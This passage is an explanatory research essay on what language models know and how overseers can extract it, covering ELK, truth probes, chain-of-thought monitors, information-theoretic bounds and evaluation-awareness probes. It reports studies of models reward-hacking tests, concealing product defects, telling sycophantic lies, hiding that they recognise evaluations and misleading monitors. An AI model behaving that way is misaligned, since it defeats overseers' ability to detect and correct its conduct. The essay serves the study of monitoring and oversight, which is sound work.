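Dretske's solution was a learning period. While someone is learning a concept, the right kind of thing reliably accompanies the internal state, and this fixes what the state means. If something else triggers the state later, that is an error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls his project the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, but finds a difficulty at this step. The usual objection is that an exam question would also have triggered the state during the learning period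 if the learner had met one, so the learning period doesn't favour "test" over the wider meaning. A neural network's learning period is its training, and the same objection applies if two properties coincide throughout the training data.

*Use and usability* (2026) illustrates two other ways that a representation could count as wrong. One is to assume a task. If faces matter more to an animal than things that merely look like faces, then responding to a face-like object as a face is a mistake. The other is to assume a format. If only linearly decodable information counts, even the best linear decoder will get some cases wrong, and those could be called misrepresentations. But the decoder is wrong only about the property that a researcher chose as its target, which weakens an otherwise promising approach for V-information. If the target had been "face or face-like object", some of the same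 responses would have been correct.

### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a practical version of the problem in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out whichever plan leads to a video that people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor must have worked out the tampering to predict the video correctly.

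The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the answers only for situations simple enough for them to understand, so the developer has to hope that the reporter stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is.
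- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

If people never make mistakes on the training questions, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. When a plan fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the simulator reports that it is safe.

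We can put a number on how good the simulator looks. Let T be the true answer to a question for which "yes" and "no" are equally common, and let B be what people believe. Suppose B is right 95% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. A reporter that tracks B perfectly then carries

I(T; B) = 1 − H(0.05) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

about the truth. The 90% accurate verdicts in earlier examples carried only 0.53 bits. By this measure the human simulator is the better source, yet it is wrong in every case where people are wrong, and those are the cases for which the overseer wanted a reporter.

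Conditional mutual information gives a fairer comparison. For somebody who already knows what people believe, the simulator adds nothing. Suppose the 90% accurate reporter, R, makes errors unrelated to the human ones. It then disagrees with people 14% of the time, and

I(T; R | B) = H(0.14) − H(0.1) ≈ 0.58 − 0.47 ≈ 0.12 bits

That is out of only 0.29 bits of remaining uncertainty. When R disagrees with people, the probability that they are wrong rises from 5% to about 32%, which is a good reason to investigate. Estimating this quantity requires questions that people get wrong but the researcher can label correctly. Old misconceptions can supply some, but researchers can't correctly label a plan that fools everyone, including them.

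Rewarding a reporter for depending on the predictor's internal state doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or sensitive to changes in that state. A dishonest reporter could get the reward by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would then share information with the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor had worked out.

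### Probes that fail on "not"

Experiments on language models have found a much simpler failure. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that probes could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes, which were small neural networks, on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training data. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer.

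Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They added the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes had seen the affirmative version of every test statement and many examples of negation, but they scored only 53% to 60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably found something that is correlated with truth in simple sentences.

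*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation, in which a probe trained only on affirmative statements reads a mixture of two directions. One separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. In a simple version of this picture, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The relevant part of the activations is then

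τ t_G + τp t_P

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the one that reverses. The product τp is +1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", so t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". Suppose the directions are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. A probe that reads t_G + t_P scores an affirmative statement at τ(1 + 4) = 5τ and a negated one at τ(1 − 4) = −3τ, so it gets every negated statement backwards.

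*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple factual statements had an AUROC of nearly 1 on similar statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France" but don't yet account for the "not".

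A probe with an AUROC of 0 would fail completely as a lie detector, but reversing its scores would make it perfect, so the scores have as much mutual information with the truth as a perfect probe's would. Similarly, the human simulator's answers are always false in the cases where people are wrong, so within those cases they carry a full bit about the truth.

### Looking for truth without labels

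Researchers could avoid copying human errors if they didn't need human labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question it takes two versions of a text, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and trains a probe p on their activations to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

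The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, and hoped that few features other than knowledge would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the question paired with the answers "yes" and "no". A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss, consistency and confidence, zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

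In one experiment, they asked a model with 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes then identified the added word perfectly, and on average the probes did no better than chance on the reviews. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up the added word. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model did contain information about whether they were positive or negative, but the unsupervised methods had found the most prominent feature instead.

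A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies, although they did well on other topics. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that the features may not track Alice's beliefs. In the version with explicit opinions, the probe might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

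Adding more consistency conditions would rule out features such as the one for "banana", but probably not features that represent what some group of people believes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed", plus the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed", is always 1. The same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. That seems right for models trained on such text, and each of those sets of beliefs would be roughly consistent.

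### Whether truth probes transfer

Later work on truth probes trained with labels is more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that capable models have consistent truth directions, which simple linear probes can find, and that weaker models don't. It also acknowledges that these probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts.

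The broadest test is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This is good evidence that the probes hadn't just learned something about one subject. But the fictional statements labelled true include one that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which never happened. A probe that gives such statements high scores may be tracking what the relevant texts support, which for ordinary facts is usually also true.

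They also built two datasets of lies. For the first, they asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Comparing the model's answer with its own earlier one separates lying from being wrong. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it violated the instruction. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 on both datasets, where guessing scores 0.5.

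Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction could still exist despite these failures, because a probe trained on one domain may fail to find it. A single linear probe they trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. They also found directions that worked in only one domain. In their view, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, which would explain why some earlier researchers found a common direction and others didn't.

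The joint probe is useful, but it probably does not track truth. When the model is pretending to be dishonest, the labels count true statements as lies and false ones as honest, so the probe isn't following the literal truth of the statement there. It might be tracking whether the model is doing what the context calls for, or a combination of features that happens to fit all the labels. In a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while most domain-specific directions slightly increased it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model uses the specific directions and that the general one may be a blend of them.

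An overseer would still have difficulty detecting kinds of lies that aren't in a probe's training data. Ying and colleagues can predict almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer by comparing its direction with the direction of one trained on the new domain, but training the second probe requires labelled lies of the new kind. Labels for deception are also hard to justify. Smith and Chughtai (2025) consider models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or has something like a conditioned reflex. They think that in the worst case there may be no fact that settles such questions for current models.

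### Standards for representation and belief

If transfer isn't enough, we need to say what else a representation of truth requires. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three criteria that are widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property (information);
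2. the system uses that information to perform its task (use);
3. it could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input (misrepresentation).

Harding includes the third because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property it doesn't have. So if the suggestion is right, BERT should classify the sentence as grammatical once we alter the activations so that the later layers treat "waltzes" as a noun.

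*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a representation to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires them to be roughly consistent, to cover combinations such as "A and B", and to stay the same when we rephrase a sentence. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when deciding what to write. For instance, if we push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella for the rain.

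Harding's information criterion corresponds to accuracy, and both lists include use. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out misrepresentation because anything that represents truth could obviously assign the wrong truth value to a claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation, it argues, explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation needn't mention them. Herrmann and Levinstein's argument is fair once we know that a state represents truth, but that is in doubt here. If the state represents common belief, it isn't wrong when it marks a popular misconception as true.

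Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the uniformity requirement is also partly for our benefit. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, just not in a form we could easily read. A lack of uniformity therefore doesn't show that the model knows nothing.

### Which standards an information measure can test

Of Harding's criteria, an information measure directly tests only the information criterion. The others mostly don't fit because they concern a single decoding that has to stay the same, while an information measure uses the best decoder for whatever data we give it.

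Measuring accuracy shows whether the information is about the truth or about something correlated with it. Levinstein and Herrmann describe someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle's predictions carry perfect information, but the accurate forecasts aren't his beliefs, since he invests according to his own predictions. To test accuracy, we need to fix the decoder first and then measure its loss on new statements without flipping its answers.

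Measuring coherence has a similar problem. A researcher could measure the mutual information between a probe's verdicts on statements and its verdicts on their negations, without knowing which statements are true. But if "yes" and "no" are equally common, the result is 1 bit whether the two verdicts are always opposite, as they should be, or always the same.

V-information is more useful for testing uniformity, provided that we pool the subjects. Suppose an activation is +1 for true statements about cities and −1 for false ones, and the reverse for statements about numbers. A linear decoder trained on either subject alone extracts one bit about truth. If we mix the subjects equally, a single linear decoder extracts nothing, even if another activation records the subject, because truth is the exclusive-or of the two activations. The gap between the separate results and the pooled result measures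 the lack of uniformity.

Information measures cannot test for use or misrepresentation, because both depend on what the later layers do with the activations. Testing for them requires interventions. A representation of what people believe might still meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. It would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, and similar across subjects. A model that predicts human writing would also benefit from using it, so interfering with it would make the model worse at its task.

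To distinguish truth from popular opinion, a researcher could test whether the model uses its supposed representation of truth on tasks where acting on a common misconception leads to failure, such as predicting the result of an experiment that surprises most people. If the model succeeds, but fails when the researcher changes the representation, then the representation probably isn't just a record of popular opinion. It could still be a record of expert opinion, and the researcher can only set tasks where someone has already discovered that the common belief is wrong.

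## Whether an overseer can get the information out

An overseer deciding whether to accept a model's program needs to find out whether the program is sound, and may not care what the model's activations represent. On this view, oversight depends on what the overseer can learn by observing the model, whatever we say the model knows.

The main test case is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current language models write out before they answer. A second language model, the monitor, can read this reasoning and flag signs of misconduct before the first model acts. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use mutual information to work out how much information a monitor can gain from the reasoning.

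### The most a monitor can gain

Their analysis has four variables:

- X is the prompt, for example a programming task with two tests that the program has to pass.
- Z is the reasoning.
- O is the output, here the finished program.
- Y is the property the overseer is monitoring, for example whether the program solves the task or just returns memorised answers to the two tests.

They assume that Y depends only on the output and the prompt. An ideal monitor knows the true probability of each value of Y, given what it has read, and guesses the most probable one. Let δ be the increase in its accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then, with information in nats,

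0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The gain can't be negative because an ideal monitor can ignore the reasoning. For any one prompt and piece of reasoning, reading the reasoning can't raise the monitor's highest probability by more than the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probabilities after reading from those before. Averaged over prompts and reasoning, D equals I(Y; Z | X). The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

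The bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises the others fall by the same total, and no single rise can exceed half the total absolute change. The gain is therefore at most √(I(Y; Z | X)/2). Suppose half the programs contain memorised answers and the reasoning lets a monitor spot them with 90% accuracy, with errors equally common in both directions. The reasoning then provides 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, of information. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 percentage points, compared with a limit of 86 under the original bound and 43 under the tighter one.

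Because of the square root, even a little information can raise accuracy noticeably at first. In the same example, a hundredth of a bit is enough to raise it from 50% to nearly 56%. High accuracy requires much more information. Anwar and colleagues calculate that when a yes/no property has 1 bit of uncertainty, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits and 99% requires at least 0.92.

The bound limits the gain but doesn't guarantee one. In the earlier example of flawed programs, two signals carried information without improving the accuracy of yes/no guesses. Accuracy also counts a missed flaw and a false alarm equally, whereas generalised V-information can weight each error by how much it matters to the overseer.

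### Information about the wrong part of the output

If the reasoning tells us nothing about the output, it can't tell us about a property that depends on the output. The converse doesn't hold. The information that the reasoning gives about the output splits into two terms:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The total information that the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of its information about the monitored property and its information about everything else in the output. If the reasoning makes an ideal monitor more accurate, it must carry some information about the property, so the total must be positive. But the total can be large even when the reasoning carries no information about the property.

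Suppose a model writes its comments in English or French, and its program either solves the task or returns memorised answers. Given the prompt, all four combinations are equally likely. If the reasoning mentions only the language of the comments, it gives 1 bit of information about the output and none about whether the answers are memorised. An ideal monitor checking for memorised answers will therefore be right half the time, whether or not it reads the reasoning.

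This qualifies an encouraging result by Emmons and colleagues, who found that monitoring works better on tasks that models can't do without written reasoning. If a model needs its reasoning to produce the output, the reasoning and the output must share information, but not necessarily about the property the overseer cares about.

The result also depends on the assumption that Y is a property of the output. Suppose a model writes that a prompt looks like a test, then gives the answer it would have given anyway. The reasoning has no information about the output, but it shows that the model has recognised a test. So mutual information between reasoning and output isn't necessary for a claim about what the model has recognised. The accuracy bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that Y is a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers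 properties of the model, such as its awareness of its situation.

### Two ways for a real monitor to fall short

An ideal monitor knows how likely each output is after a given piece of reasoning, and it judges every output correctly. A real monitor has to approximate both. Let π(O | X, Z) be the model's actual probabilities for its outputs and q(O | X, Z) the monitor's estimate of them. Let g(Y | X, O) be the correct judgement of an output and v(Y | X, O) the monitor's judgement. The monitor's accuracy is then below the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

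ε ≤ average of D(π ‖ q) + average of D(g ‖ v)

The first term, the information gap, measures how badly the monitor interprets the reasoning. The second, the elicitation error, measures how badly it judges the property. A monitor that can't follow the mathematics in the reasoning can't predict the program, so it has an information gap. A monitor that predicts exactly the right program but fails to detect that the program's answers are memorised has an elicitation error.

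Separating the information gap from elicitation error is useful because they have different remedies. Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. They can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time or asking it better questions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. They also note that an overseer can remove the information gap by using the monitored model to predict its own outputs, but somebody still has to judge those outputs, so the elicitation error remains. The formula is too loose to predict a monitor's accuracy, since a total error of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

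If the property depends on the output, an ideal monitor would detect it at least as well from the output as from the reasoning. A real monitor may do better with the reasoning, because a stated plan to memorise the answers is easier to recognise than the memorised answers in a long program. The reasoning can therefore provide more V-information than the output while carrying less Shannon information.

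Anwar and colleagues show that an ideal monitor gains at most √(2 I(Y; L | X, Z)) by seeing the activations L as well as the reasoning. When an ordinary transformer has finished reasoning but not yet begun its answer, this bound is zero because the text determines the activations. If a probe on the activations outperforms a monitor that reads only the text at that point, the information must be easier to extract from the activations.

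### Mutual information as a training reward

The amount of information in the reasoning depends on how developers train the model, so they can try to increase it. Anwar and colleagues did this with a reward for mutual information between reasoning and output. For each prompt, the model produces 16 pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for an output o with reasoning z is

log π(o | x, z) − log [average of π(o | x, z′) over all 16 pieces of reasoning z′]

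divided by the length of the output. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the difference is about 2.1 nats before the division. If the output is equally likely after all 16, the reward is zero. Nobody has to label any examples or decide in advance which property to monitor.

The researchers tested the reward on three tasks that models could hack, which means earning the task's reward without really doing the task. In the programming task, the model saw two tests, and a hidden third test helped show whether its program was general. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and earned the reward for any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one. The models and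 the monitor each had 7 billion parameters. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when the monitor judged it honest.

| Task | Rewards | Monitor accuracy | Hacks | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Programming | Task, monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Programming | Task, monitor, information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Maths | Task | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
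| Maths | Task, monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Maths | Task, monitor, information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean | Task | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task, monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Task, monitor, information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

Other researchers had warned that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor makes its reasoning less informative, and this happened in all three tasks. On maths and Lean, the monitor did badly even when the model was not rewarded for satisfying it. Models trained with the information reward hacked far less and gave correct outputs more often. A different 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on Lean.

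The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a model has mostly stopped hacking, a monitor that called every output honest would be right about 88% of the time on programming, 99% on maths and 74% on Lean. The real monitor was only slightly more accurate than that on programming, and less accurate on maths and Lean. The experiments clearly show that the reward changed the models' behaviour, but they don't clearly show that the monitor got much information out of the models' reasoning.

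The reward is also only a rough estimate of mutual information. Its average was negative in some maths runs, although true mutual information is never negative. On Lean, 53% of the reasoning contained the complete output, which easily makes the output predictable. But removing the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy on Lean by less than half a percentage point, so copying doesn't explain the results.

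A more basic limitation is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret scores as well as reasoning that anyone can follow. This weakness comes from mutual information itself. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for misleading the monitor. In the run with by far the highest estimated mutual information, the monitor couldn't follow the reasoning, although the model also did badly at its task.

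### Restoring reasoning that has become uninformative

In October 2026, several of the same researchers tried the reward on models whose reasoning had already become a poor guide to their outputs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used no task reward, labels or feedback from a monitor, though they kept a reward for correct formatting in the programming experiment. They changed the method to concentrate training on the least informative reasoning and to penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that the text keeps its meaning.

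The experiment started with a programming model that hacked 86.3% of the time and a monitor that caught 1.4% of the hacks. After training with a penalty, the model hacked 26.6% of the time. The monitor caught 37.4% of those hacks, so it still missed most of them, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of other outputs. Correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. After training without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of other outputs, and only 20.7% of programs were correct. These figures are better evidence than overall accuracy because they separate hacks from other outputs.

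The researchers then gave the retrained model's reasoning to the original model and let it write the program. It got 47.6% right, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning. When the retrained model wrote the program from the same reasoning, it got 48.2% right. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the reasoning, which the original model could use without retraining.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes between training that leads a model to reveal the strategy it was already following and training that leads it to adopt a different one. The programming results mostly fit the second description. Either change helps an overseer who deploys the new model, but an overseer who wants to find out what the old model knew about its faulty programs would learn little from a new model that writes better ones.

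Another experiment used a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects under a training method from other researchers. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of conversations about faulty products, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Training on mutual information reduced denials to 24.5% and made the remaining ones much easier to detect, with the monitor catching 93.1% of them.

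The method also recovered some of the completeness and readability, as rated by a language model, that a model's reasoning lost when training shortened it. On a set of difficult science questions, it recovered 56% of the drop in rating and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the drop in rating.

For models with no induced defect, two monitors predicted from partial reasoning whether the final answer would be unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the better monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, rose from 63.8% before training to 74.6% after. The balanced accuracy of a linear probe on the activations rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. The probe beat both monitors before and after training, on HarmBench and on two other sets of requests.

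Most of the recovery results come from models that researchers deliberately made hard to monitor. It is unclear whether the method would work on problems that arise naturally in stronger models, or whether the improvement would last through further training.

### An overseer at least as well informed as the model

Monitors like these test for one property at a time. The standard in *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) is older and much stronger. For every question, the overseer's beliefs should be at least as good as any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to the model. If the model had noticed a flaw in a plan, an overseer who met this standard would have noticed it too. A reporter that only repeats what people already believe would not be enough to meet the standard.

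The overseer here is a question-answering system, such as a person with AI assistants, and we learn its beliefs by asking it. We can't rely on asking the model, so Christiano allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to it. We might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Or, if a program outputs 1 for 113327 and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, we might conclude that it believes 113327 is prime. Different methods can give different beliefs, and the overseer has to do at least as well as all of them.

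It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate about every quantity. Even learning a true fact can move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" from the point of view of a third party. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ those ascribed to the model, and E the third party's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if

E[Q | Φ] = E[E₁(Q) | Φ]

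for every bounded quantity Q and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂. Let Q be 1 if a program is flawed and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the overseer gives a flaw a probability of 0.1 and the beliefs ascribed to the model give it 0.9. The third party, knowing both numbers, should still say 0.1. If they would move towards 0.9, the model has something to teach that the overseer hasn't learned.

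A reader pointed out that if the third party has just thought of a random number, the equation in this definition fails unless the overseer knows the number too. Christiano considers this a defect and hopes a better definition will avoid it, probably by saying what makes a belief justified. He writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so for now he compares sets of beliefs instead.

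He also leaves "reasonable" vague, and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. Foolish ascriptions do no harm, because the overseer can easily match them. If we said that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please God, those beliefs would be no better than guesses. But someone could make a cleverer ascription and credit the untrained network with every answer in its decoder's table of truths, and the overseer would then have to know everything in the table. Christiano wants to exclude ascriptions where the hard work lies in making the ascription, much as Aaronson did with the waterfall that plays chess, but he doesn't say how to measure that work.

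Even with a sensible limit, the standard is hard to meet. If a model predicts events in a room by simulating every atom, we might reasonably ascribe beliefs to it about the people inside, and the overseer would have to work out those beliefs from the atoms. Christiano hopes this would take little more effort than finding the simulation, but he doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists would meet the standard without further ideas. No one can test a real overseer against the standard either, because the ways of ascribing beliefs are hypothetical and cover every possible question.

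### Whether this changes the subject

One objection to measuring what an overseer can extract is that the result depends on the overseer as well as the model. If a developer replaces a weak monitor with a strong one, the overseer can learn more, but the model hasn't changed, so it would be strange to say that its knowledge has grown. Equating what the overseer can extract with what the model knows could also be dangerous, because a developer whose monitor found nothing would conclude that there was nothing to find. With the monitor that caught 1.4% of hacks, the developer would have made that mistake for almost every hack.

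The reply is that an overseer has to act on what they can find out. If they are at least as well informed as the model about everything that affects the decision, they can decide well without settling what the model knows. Christiano takes this position when a reader asks whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. He answers that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes.

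This reply is good when the decision is about a program or a plan, but less convincing when it is about the model, because an overseer who has found a flaw in a program may still want to know whether the model had noticed it. The reply also depends on the overseer being at least as well informed as the model, which we can't establish without some account of the model's information or beliefs.

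## Three claims about current models on which the views disagree

The six views disagree about three claims that developers and overseers already act on: that a model knows when someone is testing it, that it knows more facts than it states, and that it no longer knows certain facts after training meant to remove them.

### What models say about being tested

What a model writes is the easiest evidence to collect that it recognises tests, but what it writes depends on whether anyone asks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus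 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

An overseer who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. The answers to the institute's question aren't conclusive either, because the question may have prompted the model to consider something it hadn't considered during the interaction. Later models don't show a simple trend. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and its tests, called the model's rates of evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". In the same month, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported much more stated awareness than in earlier models.

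Probes might detect that a model recognizes an evaluation even when the model doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested probes built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they presented a task as coming from a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, the probes distinguished prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models. Another language model, acting as a judge, found that at least 93.9% of each model's responses didn't state any awareness of being evaluated.

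The probe's score for a prompt and the judge's rating of the response shared less than 0.04 nats of information, or about 0.06 bits. Random directions did about as well. These values are low partly because the responses so rarely mentioned tests, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that what a model represents is almost unrelated to what it writes. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. The judge's ratings had an entropy of about 0.24 nats for the model that mentioned tests most often. For the model that mentioned them least, the entropy was only 0.014 nats, so even a perfect probe couldn't have reached 0.04 nats.

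### Tests or the style of tests

Benchmark questions are often formatted differently from ordinary requests, so a probe could separate the two by format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a linear probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests of similar length, then had another model rewrite the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

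At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, close to the 98.8% for real benchmark questions. It classified none of the prompts from a conversational benchmark as evaluations. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

Devbunova then trained another probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This probe classified all of the conversational test prompts as evaluations, but only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't quite show that the model represents testing, because the probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. All the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, and a single model rewrote all the ordinary requests. Neither probe classified any prompts from two well-known safety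 benchmarks as evaluations, which is a serious gap for an overseer who mainly wants to know about safety tests.

The same doubt applies to some earlier work. One training set for *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* contrasts textbook questions about other people's beliefs with real user requests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that probes detect more test awareness in larger models. They trained the probes on artificial pairs of prompts and tested them on a separate dataset, which is a better design, but that dataset's test and deployment prompts could still differ in style.

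However, sensitivity to layout doesn't rule out knowledge. A student who recognises an exam by its layout still knows that it is an exam. It matters more whether the model treats the layout as evidence of a test, so that better evidence could outweigh it.

### A model that marks suspected tests

Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B that helps answer this. They wrote a fictional account of a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them, and trained the model on about 164,000 documents based on that account. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while continuing to use the sign. Researchers can use the sign to identify which prompts the model treats as tests, which they can't determine from a prompt's source.

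When the instructions identified the model as a member of the fictional family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The rate was 14.8% on real users' requests and 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the MMLU rate to 0.1%, although the questions had the same layout.

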